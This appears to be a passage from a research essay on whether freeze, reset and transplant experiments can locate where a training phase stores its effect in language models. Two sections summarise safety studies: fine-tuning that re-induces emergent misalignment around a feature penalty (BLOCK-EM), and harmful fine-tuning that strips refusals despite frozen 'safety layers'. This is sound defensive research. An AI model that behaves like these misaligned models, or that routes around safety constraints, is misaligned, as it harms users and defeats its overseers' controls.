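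Even against the less favorable baseline, a tiny change has a large effect on the six-test average. Together with the single-layer result, this is a problem for inferring where a change is stored from which parameters are sufficient to produce it. Training all the weights in one layer can recover most of an RL gain, but so can training a handful of numbers that act on matrices throughout the network. If sufficiency showed where the change is stored, the first experiment would place it in one layer and the second would place it throughout the network.

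Morris and colleagues suggest that such a small update can be enough because of the reward. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per response, and over many responses the useful signal accumulates while irrelevant variation cancels. SFT instead trains the model to fit every token of an example, whether or not it matters. This may explain why RL does better than SFT with tiny updates, but it does not explain how small the update can be. Four responses to each of 7,500 problems, over three passes, give up to 90,000 bits of reward, while 13 numbers of 16 bits each hold 208 bits.

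A more likely explanation is that the model could already solve many of these problems and needed only a small change to do so reliably. Morris and colleagues themselves note that Qwen models may have been pretrained on similar problems. If a small change is enough, training any of several parts of the model may produce it, and a high layer contribution then reflects how small the required change is more than where ordinary training makes it.

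Research on editing facts in language models had already distinguished where a fact can be written from where it is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined causal tracing, a method that scrambles part of the input and then restores the network's internal activity one place at a time to see where that brings back the right answer. They found that the tracing results gave essentially no guidance about which layer to edit to change a fact, although many researchers had assumed that the layers it picked out were the right ones. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing did not place the fact. Writing a new fact into a layer therefore doesn't show that the old fact was there, and the same caution applies to training a gain from RL into a layer.

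### When the necessary layers and the sufficient layers differ

Li and colleagues divided their vision-language models into early, middle and late thirds and froze one third at a time during RL. Freezing either the middle or the late third removed most of the gain, while freezing the early third had a much weaker effect. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that training a single layer is enough to produce the gain.

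Freezing the late third of Li and colleagues' models did a great deal of harm, even though all the early and middle layers could still train. If one middle layer could recover most of the gain by itself in those models, the harm should have been small. Either no middle layer can do so, or training the other layers alongside it somehow prevents it from learning what it could learn alone. The first explanation seems more likely, and it may merely reflect a difference in the tasks, since Li and colleagues' models had to connect images with reasoning and had already been through supervised training on reasoning examples. Zhang and colleagues' finding may therefore not extend to every model that goes through RL. Running both tests on one model would settle whether the two results conflict.

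In SFT, the layers that change most are not the best ones to train. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the published base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Both the attention weights and the representations changed most near the top. In the largest model, the CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer.

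Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models themselves, with adapters in selected layers. On GSM8K, adapters in the middle of OLMo2-7B gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for standard LoRA throughout the network. Training only the bottom fifth or the top fifth of the layers made performance worse. They saw the same tendency in the larger OLMo2 models and in Mistral-7B.

Zhao and colleagues think the top layers change so readily that new information overwrites old features there, while the middle layers can combine the new with the old. They conclude that effective fine-tuning is localised in the architecture. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that the middle is a good place to train. In the published models, where every layer could change, most of the measurable change was in the top layers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this change was mostly useless or harmful. They may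 be right, but the success of another run with different trainable layers does not show what the change did. The middle-only run also did better than the run with adapters everywhere, so its solution can hardly be the other run's with the unnecessary parts removed.

### What stable rankings reveal

Defenders of the single-layer evidence have a good reply to much of this. Zhang and colleagues found that training a middle layer alone works much better than training one near either end, and that the layers rank in much the same order across mathematics, code and agent tasks. If a small change to any layer were enough, every layer would score about the same. An accident of one training run would not produce such a consistent ranking, so the ranking must reflect something about the model.

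It may reflect something that was there before RL began. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports the effects of removing layers from base models and from versions further trained with instruction tuning, RL or distillation (training on another model's outputs). Mathematical reasoning depended on a few critical layers. Removing them cut accuracy by as much as 80%, and the same layers stayed critical after every kind of further training. Factual recall had no such layers, and removing any single layer caused only a small drop in accuracy.

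This suggests reading a layer's contribution as leverage, meaning how much a small adjustment to that layer changes the answers. Pretraining gives some layers a large role in reasoning, and these layers have high leverage. RL on one of them alone then works well, even if an unrestricted run would spread its changes over the whole stack. Leverage is a real property of the network and worth measuring, particularly for anyone who wants to train a model cheaply.

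If the ranking reflects the layers' leverage, researchers should be able to predict much of it from the base model before any RL, for instance by removing layers one at a time. The ranking need not match the layers that an unrestricted run changes most. If the ranking instead shows where ordinary RL stores its gain, it should match where the useful changes occur in an unrestricted run.

Observations of unrestricted runs are mixed so far. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that GRPO reorganised representations most in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, around layer 12, and left early and late layers comparatively stable, which agrees well with the single-layer ranking. But *Capsule Lens* (2026) followed the vision-language model Qwen2-VL through training with PPO, another RL algorithm, and found the change almost entirely in the final layer. The two studies used different models, tasks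 and algorithms, and the shift in the second was small. Neither study measured how much of the gain depended on the changes it found.

Stability alone does not favour whole layers as the unit of storage either. In the study of small subnetworks, the scattered sets of weights that RL changed also overlapped far more than expected by chance across different seeds, training data and algorithms. The layer pattern and the weight pattern describe the same kind of training at different scales.

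A more direct test of where the model stores the gain from RL would be to take a model trained with every layer trainable, find the layer with the highest contribution, and reset only that layer to its weights from before RL. The score should fall most of the way back to the base model's if that layer holds most of the gain, and barely change if the gain is spread thinly over 28 layers.

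## The objection that the trainable layers compensate

A small drop in score in a freeze ablation may mean that the frozen block contributed little in the free run, or that it contributed a good deal and the other layers compensated once it was frozen. We cannot tell which from the size of the drop. When Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers 8–14 of the French encoder, the score dropped only slightly, which either explanation could account for.

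### A model with two weights

Take a model with one weight in each of two layers, so that its output is $w_2 w_1 x$. Let the input $x$ be 1, which makes the output the product of the weights, and suppose that a training phase demands an output of 4. The loss is half the squared error. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = (4 - w_1w_2)\,w_2, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = (4 - w_1w_2)\,w_1.$$

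Multiplying the first rate by $2w_1$ and the second by $2w_2$ gives the same expression, so $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ change at the same rate and the difference $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays constant. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) generalises this to fully connected networks, proving that the difference between the sums of squared weights in neighbouring layers stays constant.

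If both weights start at 1, the difference $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays at 0, so the free run ends with both weights at 2. If $w_1$ starts at 1 and $w_2$ at 0, the difference stays at 1, and the free run ends near $w_1 = 2.13$ and $w_2 = 1.88$. The table gives the share of the phase's gain that each intervention loses, with each model scored by its output.

| Intervention | Output, start (1, 1) | Gain lost | Output, start (1, 0) | Gain lost |
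|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free run) | 4 | 0% | 4 | 0% |
| Freeze $w_1$ | 4 | 0% | 4 | 0% |
| Freeze $w_2$ | 4 | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Freeze both | 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Reset $w_1$ after the free run | 2 | 67% | 1.88 | 53% |
| Reset $w_2$ after the free run | 2 | 67% | 0 | 100% |

From the first starting point, both weights double when both are free to train, and resetting either one afterward loses two thirds of the gain. Freezing either weight during training does not reduce the gain, because the other grows to 4. A researcher who ran only the two freezing experiments might wrongly conclude that neither weight matters.

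The second start is more misleading, because the freezes appear to show clearly that the phase stores its whole effect in $w_2$. Freezing $w_2$ at 0 prevents any gain, since the output is then 0 whatever $w_1$ does, and the gradient for $w_1$ is 0 as well. Freezing $w_1$ loses none of the gain, because $w_2$ can reach 4 by itself. But in the free run $w_2$ stopped at 1.88 while $w_1$ more than doubled, and resetting $w_1$ loses 53% of the gain. A freeze ablation therefore shows whether a weight needs to change, but it can't show whether that weight carried part of the change in the free run.

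The reset percentages from the first start add up to 133%, so they are not shares either. The total exceeds 100% because the two weights multiply each other, so the loss from resetting one depends on how large the other has become.

Both *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) and *Get rich quick* (2024) point out that real training breaks the conservation law because it takes finite steps on random batches. The example does not depend on the law holding exactly. With a step size of 0.1, the second free run ends at about (2.08, 1.93) instead, and resetting $w_1$ loses 52% of the gain. The starting weights matter more. In a small model that *Get rich quick* solves exactly, the layers' learning rates and the relative sizes of their starting weights together determine how much the model learns new features. In a pretrained transformer, how a phase divides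 its changes among the layers may similarly depend on the weights left by earlier phases.

Something close to the second example happens in larger networks. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports experiments that varied how much of a deep network could train between its first layer and its output layer. They tracked the network's alignment, a measure of how far it had learned the relevant features. When the deep layers were frozen, alignment kept rising and the learned structure was in the first layer. When the deep layers trained at a comparable rate, alignment also rose, but part of the structure moved into them. Judging the freeze by alignment alone would suggest that the deep layers play no part in learning these features, even though they hold some of the learned structure when they can train. Freezing did affect the loss, which stayed flat when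 the deep layers were frozen and fell when they could train.

### What joint freezes can catch

From the first start in the two-weight model, only freezing both weights reveals that the phase depends on them. The same test works for blocks of layers. For two blocks $A$ and $B$, one can compare the drop from freezing both with the sum of the separate drops:

$$I(A,B) = D(A \cup B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

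A large positive $I$ suggests that each block can compensate when the other is frozen. In the two-weight model, $I$ is 3, which is the entire gain. For the attention and feed-forward parts of Bogoychev's translation model, it is 16.8 BLEU points. A negative $I$ suggests that part of the gain requires changes in both blocks. If freezing either block alone removes 80% of the gain, freezing both is unlikely to remove 160%, so $I$ would probably be negative.

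The same problem arises in work on trained networks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes two situations in which disabling one component at a time gives misleading results. In overdetermination, several causes are each enough to produce an effect, so removing any one of them changes nothing. In preemption, a backup component takes over only when the main one fails, as happens with some attention heads. Both kinds of redundancy are common in neural networks, and the paper suggests that researchers may have to search over sets of components. During training, however, the substitute need not exist beforehand, because the trainable layers can learn it.

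*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), a study of how image networks learn shortcuts, shows why blocks may need to be tested together. Shortcuts are features that predict the right label only because the training data is skewed. In one set of fine-tuned models, no single block contributed much more than the others. The measured effects generally grew as more layers were involved, and layers interacted so strongly that the sum of their individual contributions did not explain the total effect.

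The number of runs needed to test every combination rises quickly with the number of parts that can be frozen. The French encoder has three blocks (0–7, 8–14 and 15–21), which gives three single freezes and three joint freezes that still leave a block to train. Touchent and de la Clergerie ran two of these six during the CLM phase. Testing every combination of the 22 individual layers would take more than four million runs, so in practice a researcher has to choose a few coarse blocks and can't detect compensation within a block.

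Joint freezes also fail to detect compensation that works in only one direction. From the second start, freezing $w_1$ loses nothing, freezing $w_2$ loses 4 and freezing both loses 4, so $I$ is 0. The separate drops add up to the joint drop, as they would if $w_2$ held the whole benefit. The reset shows that it does not. Freezing $w_1$ loses nothing because $w_2$ can replace $w_1$, but not the reverse.

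### Compensation takes training

The zeros in the table depend on training continuing until the output reaches 4. With both weights starting at 1 and a step size of 0.01, freezing one weight removes more than half of the gain after 50 steps and less than 1% after 500. The trainable weight needs the extra steps partly because it has to change more, and partly because the frozen weight stays at 1, which keeps the trainable weight's gradient small. Whether a researcher reports a large drop or none therefore depends on when they stop training.

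Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found a comparable effect of training time in a language model. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, to give incorrect financial advice. After one pass through the data, about 40% of its answers on a separate test were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning.

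They looked for the cause in the output of layer 20, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected 20 features by testing them in both directions. Pushing the original model's activations along one of these features made it more misaligned, and pushing the misaligned model's activations the opposite way made it less so. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those features:

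$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, on the square of any movement by a selected feature in the misaligned direction, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. With a very high $\lambda$, misalignment fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers became incoherent.

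The penalty directly affects only the layers up to 20, since later layers have no influence on layer 20's output. Layers 21–32 could therefore learn to work around it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers as well, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its normal level, so the block seemed to work after one pass through the data.

The misalignment came back with longer training, reaching about 32% after two passes with $\lambda$ at 3,000. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the model had learned to produce the same behaviour without reactivating the 20 features. This is compensation in a looser sense than in a freeze ablation, because the penalty restricted features rather than weights.

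One possible explanation was that layers 21–32 had learned to recover the misaligned behaviour from the constrained output of layer 20. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this by repeating the longer training with layers 21–32 frozen, and the misalignment still returned. The later layers therefore don't have to change for it to return, though they may still contribute when they are free to train. The compensation objection applies to this freeze too, because the earlier layers may have learned changes that the later ones would otherwise have learned.

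Ustaomeroglu and Qu examined a model that had already become misaligned again. As it generated each token, they replaced its activations at layer 20 with those of the original model. Misalignment disappeared, although layers 21–32 kept their fine-tuned weights. The later layers therefore could not produce misalignment from the original model's activations, and its source must already have been present at layer 20. A new search at layer 20 also found other features that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment, with about 60% of the average effect of the first set. Penalising both sets together kept misalignment consistently lower. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the layers up to 20 had learned to produce misalignment in a way that avoided the penalty, which is the most likely explanation.

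Layers 21–32 could still have carried part of the change. In the second two-weight example, the change in $w_1$ is neither necessary nor sufficient, since freezing $w_1$ during training loses none of the gain and putting its final value into the starting model gives an output of $2.13 \times 0 = 0$. Yet resetting $w_1$ to its original value after training loses 53% of the gain. Resetting layers 21–32 of the misaligned model to their original weights would test whether they play a similar part.

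### Two results on protecting refusals

Two 2024 studies tested whether freezing parts of a language model would keep fine-tuning from weakening its refusals of harmful requests, and their results differed. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues identified a run of middle layers that helps a model tell malicious requests from ordinary ones. Freezing those layers during fine-tuning did much to preserve refusals. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues froze individual weights they had identified as critical to safety, but this helped only when the fine-tuning was slight. They suggested that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the frozen ones.

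That suggestion amounts to compensation, but a failed freeze is weak evidence for it. The freeze would also fail if the researchers had frozen the wrong weights, which is a real possibility. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods of finding the parts of a model responsible for safety, using ten sets of harmful requests. If those parts were a fixed feature of the model, each method should have found nearly the same region from every set. For three of the methods, the overlap between regions was mostly low to moderate, and it fell further once they excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary requests. They could not reproduce the fourth method's identification of safety layers.

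Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, largely reconcile the two results. They studied six models from four families that had lost their refusals through harmful fine-tuning. Copying the original model's internal state at a single layer into the damaged model restored the refusals if the layer was deep enough, and the depth at which this began to work was reproducible for each model. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning.

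When the data contained few harmful examples, the freeze helped preserve refusals in four of the six models. It helped more than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere, so the position of the frozen layers mattered, not just their number. With more harmful examples, all six models lost their refusals despite the freeze. The amount of training against refusal can therefore explain much of the disagreement between the 2024 studies.

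The same experiments give unusually direct evidence of compensation. In the models trained with frozen layers, Lee and colleagues found the damage above the frozen block. In one model they also tried a smaller freeze that left the original site free to change, and the damage stayed at its original depth. It moved upward only when the freeze covered that site. The freeze therefore caused the move, and the model still lost the same behaviour through changes elsewhere.

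The substitute was not fully equivalent, because all six models scored lower on a separate measure of how unsafe their answers were with the freeze than without it. Some answers were safe without explicitly refusing, and many of these gave a legal or ethical warning. Whether the other layers appear to have fully compensated can therefore depend on which score the researcher uses.

### What compensation cannot explain

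Compensation makes a freeze look less damaging than it would otherwise be. Let $R(S)$ be the loss from resetting $S$ after the free run, when the other layers have no chance to adjust, and let $C(S)$ be the part of that loss that the other layers make up when they train around a frozen $S$. The drop in the freeze ablation is then

$$D(S) = R(S) - C(S).$$

From the second two-weight start, freezing $w_1$ gives $0 = 2.12 - 2.12$, which is complete compensation, and freezing $w_2$ gives $4 = 4 - 0$, which is no compensation. In a real network, $R(S)$ can also include damage from combining layers that no longer work well together, so the difference between the two tests is only a rough measure of compensation.

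A positive $C(S)$ can hide the frozen layers' contribution but cannot cause a drop. Freezing layers 0–7 of the French encoder caused a 2.3-point drop even though the layers above had the whole CLM phase to compensate. If they partly compensated, the drop would have been larger without that compensation. The same reasoning applies to the drop that Li and colleagues found when they froze the late third of their vision-language models during RL. Freezing the early third, by contrast, gave a better model than training every layer.

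The other layers could make the drop larger because they are trained to reduce the loss, not to improve the score that the researcher measures afterwards. With layers 0–7 frozen, the upper layers of the French encoder might have become better at predicting the next word in ways that made them worse at medical tasks, which would make $C(S)$ negative. This would be harmful adaptation rather than compensation, and it would need its own evidence.

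The contrast between blocks is more vulnerable to this objection than the large drop itself, because it could partly reflect how easily the rest of the network can replace each block. Frozen layers 8–14 have trainable layers on both sides that could compensate for them, while frozen layers 0–7 have trainable layers only above them. Position does affect what a trainable layer can do for the rest of a network. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* found that one trainable layer directly after the first layer was enough to let the loss fall, while one next to the output layer was not.

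So the French result is good evidence that the benefit requires changes in layers 0–7 under that training recipe, but much weaker evidence that layers 8–14 contributed little to it when no layers were frozen. If freezing layers 8–21 together reduced the benefit by much more than the combined reductions from freezing layers 8–14 and layers 15–21 separately, the middle and late layers must have been compensating for each other in the separate freezes.

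## The view that the change lies in how layers fit together

Compensation is possible because one layer can sometimes perform another's function. Layers that train together can also come to depend on one another's particular weights, which is called co-adaptation. This raises a different objection. If the benefit of a training phase lies in how the layers fit together, no single block holds it.

### Freezing a network's own layers

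The classic evidence comes from Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, into two halves and trained an eight-layer classifier on one half. It labelled 62.5% of new images correctly. They then froze its first few layers, reset the layers above to new random weights, and retrained those upper layers on the same half.

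Freezing the first one or two layers did not reduce accuracy. Freezing three, four or five did, with the largest drops at four and five. With six or seven frozen, accuracy was nearly back to its original level.

Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the drop occurred because features in neighbouring middle layers had adapted to each other in a fragile way, which the upper layers could not relearn alone. When they let the copied layers train as well, the drop disappeared. Missing features cannot explain the drop, because the original classifier had used the same frozen layers to reach 62.5% on the same task. Upper weights that reach 62.5% with those layers therefore exist, but training from a new random start did not find them. If the frozen layers had lacked something, freezing seven of them should also have hurt more than freezing four, but it did not. When the freezing extended near the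 top, only one or two layers had to be relearned, and that was easy.

This experiment was a control for moving layers between tasks. Layers trained on one half of the categories did worse when reused for the other half. The control showed that broken co-adaptation caused most of the drop in performance at layers three to five. Features too specific to the first half caused most of it only at layers six and seven.

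The result comes from one network design, with few runs at each depth because each network took nine and a half days to train. The experiment is also harsher than a freeze ablation of a later training phase, where the trainable layers start from weights that already suit the frozen ones. But a milder form of the same difficulty could arise there if training only part of a network cannot reach a solution that training all of it would find. The 2.3-point drop from freezing layers 0–7 of the French encoder might then mean that the low and upper layers had to change together.

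### Transplants in the French encoder

Touchent and de la Clergerie tested whether the benefit of the CLM detour could be moved from one finished model to another. They copied blocks of layers from the detour model into the MLM-only model, which kept its own embeddings and all its other layers. They scored the hybrids on DiaMED, a clinical case classification task, using a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the fixed model's output vectors, and averaged the scores over three seeds.

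| Copied from the detour model | F1 | Share of the 7.1-point gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MLM-only model) | 32.8 | 0% |
| Layers 0–7 | 31.9 | −12% |
| Layers 8–14 | 35.3 | 35% |
| Layers 15–21 | 32.4 | −6% |
| Attention in every layer | 33.9 | 15% |
| MLPs in every layer | 35.3 | 35% |
| Everything (detour model) | 39.9 | 100% |

The freezing experiments had pointed to the low layers, but transplanting those layers recovers nothing. Transplanting the middle layers recovers the most, even though freezing them during CLM did little harm.

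Together, the three blocks recover only 17% of the gap. The rest must come from layers that help only in combination, or from parts that none of the transplants copied, mainly the embeddings. Copying all 22 layers together would distinguish these possibilities, because the hybrid would differ from the detour model almost only in its embeddings.

Some shortfall is normal when layers work together. In the two-weight model that trains from (1, 1) to (2, 2), copying either finished weight into the starting model raises the output from 1 to 2, a third of the gain. The last third appears only when both weights are copied. The French result is more extreme because two of the three blocks left the model slightly worse than before.

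### Why the freezes and transplants disagree

Part of the disagreement could come from the measurements. The freeze results average eight tasks and nine seeds, all with fine-tuning, while the transplant results cover one task and three seeds, without fine-tuning. The choice of measure matters on DiaMED, where the detour model leads by 7.1 points with a linear probe but by only 4.0 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts every layer, so it might also repair a poor fit between transplanted layers and their neighbours. With three seeds, the losses of 0.9 and 0.4 points could be noise, but noise is less likely to explain why the low layers recover none of a 7.1-point gap. Fine-tuning the hybrids on all eight tasks would help check this and take fairly little compute.

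The two tests also measure different things. The low layers may have had to change mainly so that the middle layers could learn something useful. If so, copying the low layers' finished weights into another model would transfer little of the benefit.

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) found two tests disagreeing in this way. They studied RoBERTa's biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. Training only the biases worked about as well as training the whole model, with 92.4% accuracy against 92.3% on a sentiment test. But copying the biases from a fully fine-tuned model into the pretrained one did not transfer the skill, so full fine-tuning had not put the skill in the biases, even though they could learn the task.

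Even two kinds of swap can give different results. Garcia (2026) looked for redundant layers in trained models by either overwriting one layer with a copy of another or exchanging the positions of two layers. In Qwen3-8B, the two methods identified different layers as safe to remove, and removing those identified by exchange did several times less damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods did equally well.

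Touchent and de la Clergerie favour a third explanation, that the transplanted low layers did not match the middle and late layers, which had co-adapted under MLM. A toy example shows how such a mismatch can reverse a model's output. Suppose two models compute $w_2w_1x$, one with both weights at 2 and the other with both at −2. For an input of 1, each gives 4, but copying the lower weight from one into the other gives −4. The French models started from the same weights, so a complete reversal is unlikely, but smaller mismatches could have built up over 10 billion tokens of different training.

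*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports that transplants almost always failed when the two models' representations overlapped little where the layers were joined. Near the output, they failed even with a CKA of about 1.00, because the last layers turn small mismatches into large changes in the output. The donor models were altered copies of the receiving model, so the result may not hold for models trained separately. Overlap alone does not explain the French ranking. The middle layers of the two French models differ substantially, about as much as those of two MLM runs with different seeds, yet the middle transplant worked best.

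A control could measure directly how much mismatch between layers harms performance. Touchent and de la Clergerie had already trained two MLM models that differed only in their seeds. Moving layers 0–7 from one to the other would keep the training objective the same, so any drop in performance would come from the mismatch. If performance did not drop, mismatch would be a much weaker explanation for the failed transplant.

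### How far later layers depend on earlier ones

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured dependence between layers in pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version with further training. Zhou cut both models at about 60% of their depth and ran all four combinations of lower and upper parts. The score $Y$ is how strongly a combination prefers the trained model's next token to the base model's, at the first point where the two models disagree. It is measured in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. With $U$ for the lower part, $L$ for the upper part, and subscripts $B$ and $D$ for the base and trained models, the effect of swapping in the trained upper layers is

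$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B).$$

$\Delta_B$ is the effect of the change in the upper layers when they sit on top of the base model's lower layers, and $\Delta_D$ is the effect when they sit on top of the lower layers they trained with. The difference, $\mathcal{C} = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$, measures how much the effect of the change in the upper layers depends on the change in the lower layers.

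Across five pairs of base and instruction-trained models, the trained upper layers added 2.44 logits on top of their own lower layers but only 0.76 on top of the base model's lower layers. More than two thirds of their effect therefore depended on changes in the lower layers. Rotating one model's representations to match the other's as closely as possible barely changed the result, so a single rotation between the models cannot explain the difference.

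But this kind of dependence does not always occur. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the upper layers added 3.43 logits on top of the base model's lower layers and 3.28 on top of OpenMath2's own. A transplant would carry over this large change intact.

To find out what makes the difference, Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical answers in several formats. One model in each pair received format requests in ordinary language, and the other received them as invented codes. The codes increased dependence on the lower layers for every seed, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou suggests that the base model already understands an ordinary request, but the lower layers have to learn to interpret a new code. The evidence supports a shift toward the lower layers but not a general rule, since $\mathcal{C}$ was still negative in two of the three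 Llama models trained with codes.

One of Zhou's controls is close to the French case. Continued pretraining of Llama on biomedical text gave a $\mathcal{C}$ of only 0.02 on general prompts and 0.28 on biomedical ones, so learning from medical text does not by itself make upper layers depend heavily on lower ones. The French detour also switched objectives, which might have created a stronger dependence, but that would need a separate test.

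### Swaps that do find a location

Swapping blocks in finished models works well in several studies, which would rarely happen if benefits always depended on the fit between layers. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) studied how training a model to be a helpful assistant makes its answers more repetitive. Their method, Selective Layer Restoration, resets a run of consecutive layers to their pretrained weights. It recovered much of the lost variety with no further training.

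They chose the layers by asking the model for a random digit or letter within a given range. Quality was the probability the model gave to valid answers, and diversity was how evenly it spread that probability among them. They tried every run of consecutive layers and kept the one with the highest diversity among those that preserved at least 90% of the original quality. This selected layers 12–17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12–27 in Qwen2.5-7B and 17–27 in Gemma-2-9B.

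Resetting the same layers also worked on quite different tasks. In creative writing, it raised diversity by 42.5% on average and lowered quality, as scored by another language model, by 2.1%. Averaging the pretrained and final weights throughout the network raised diversity by only 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. In a test with open-ended questions, resetting the same number of layers at the bottom of the network had little effect, so the position of the reset mattered.

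Resetting the same number of layers at the top also did worse, and the paper reports the largest loss of precision in Qwen. The Qwen result is hard to interpret because Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and the chosen run of layers already extends to the top, so the two resets should be identical.

These resets show that the repetitive behaviour depends on changes in the chosen layers, but not that those changes alone would make a pretrained model repetitive. Removing an effect is easier than creating one, because breaking any essential part is enough to remove it. The French transplants were an attempt at the harder task of adding a benefit.

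Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, swapped layers in both directions and found this asymmetry. The models judged whether a human or an AI wrote German texts. Laubrock scored them by sensitivity, which is 0 at chance and negative when a model tends to get the answers backwards. In Apertus, a 32-layer model, fine-tuning had lowered sensitivity on chat messages from −0.23 to −0.73. Resetting the first eight layers of the fine-tuned model raised it to −0.27. But copying the fine-tuned versions of those layers into the base model lowered sensitivity only to −0.31, and it took 16 layers to produce the full effect. The change in the first eight layers was necessary for the effect but not sufficient, which may also be true of layers 0–7 in the French encoder.

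On summaries of textbook chapters, swapping the first eight layers could both remove and produce the effect. Some hybrids also behaved like neither of the original models. The base model scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned model −0.04, but the base model scored −0.50 with eight fine-tuned layers and 0.73 with only one. Hybrids stayed close to the original models on a judgement that fine-tuning had barely changed, but Laubrock notes that the models made that judgement well above chance, where small disturbances matter less. A hybrid's poor score, like those in the French study, may therefore reflect the combination more than the layers that were moved.

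Panigrahi and colleagues had the most success in moving a skill. They used an optimisation procedure to choose individual weights from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and grafted them into the pretrained one. Grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the total, recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned score on most of their tasks. It recovered a smaller share of the improvement over guessing. On QNLI, which has two possible answers, accuracy was 88.0% after full fine-tuning and 84.7% after grafting, so grafting recovered about 91% of that improvement.

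This does not contradict co-adaptation. The procedure could choose weights from anywhere in the network, so it could keep interdependent weights together, whereas a block transplant separates them at the block's edges. The grafted weights also went into the model where fine-tuning had started, while the French layers went into a sibling that had itself been trained on 11 billion tokens since the two models diverged. Copying layers 0–7 into the original ModernCamemBERT would be a closer comparison.

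The procedure used the task's training examples to choose the weights, so the choice was itself a kind of learning. Grafting worked after fine-tuning with SGD, a simple optimiser, but after fine-tuning with AdamW, a more common one, it worked only if a penalty had discouraged weights from moving. Whether a skill can be found in a small set of weights therefore depends partly on the training method.

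Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks between base and fine-tuned models, but the results showed much less. In OLMo2-13B, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They suggest that late layers are more tightly coupled to their neighbours, but differences this small are weak evidence for that.

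### Several tests of one question

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) set a good precedent for combining tests. Many researchers believed that image classifiers memorise odd examples in their last few layers. Maini and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them, and then used three tests to look for the memorised labels.

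First, they measured how strongly the mislabelled images influenced each layer's weights during training. These images had about as much influence as all the correctly labelled ones together, but the influence wasn't concentrated in any one layer. They then reset single layers of the finished network to their weights from earlier in training. Resetting the last layers had little effect on the memorised labels, even when the network had learned fewer than a fifth of those labels by the time the earlier weights were saved. The layers that did affect the memorised labels when reset differed between networks.

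For the third test, they reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with all the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the reset layer had not been retrained on those images. The information about the wrong labels must have survived in the other layers.

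Maini and colleagues point out that this test is conclusive only if the wrong labels come back, which shows that the retrained layer was not needed to store them. If they do not come back, the layer may have held them, or the retraining may have found a different solution. During retraining of one layer of a digit classifier, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% but ended below 10%.

All three tests gave evidence against locating memorisation in the last layers, and because they fail in different ways, their agreement is more convincing than any one result. Their agreement also suggested that whole layers were the wrong unit to examine. Switching off about five neurons or channels, on average, was enough to make the network lose a memorised label, and these were scattered over many layers.

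### Combining a freeze with a reset

The French study includes freezes and transplants but no reset. Resetting layers 0–7 of the finished detour model to their ModernCamemBERT weights would test whether the model still relies on the changes it needed during training. For any block, freezing and resetting can give four combinations of results.

| Drop from freezing | Drop from resetting | Likely explanation |
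|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Training needed the block to change, and the finished model relies on the change |
| Large | Small | The block had to change for other layers to learn, but its own change is no longer needed |
| Small | Large | Other layers can compensate during training, or the reset caused a mismatch |
| Small | Small | The model can do without the change |

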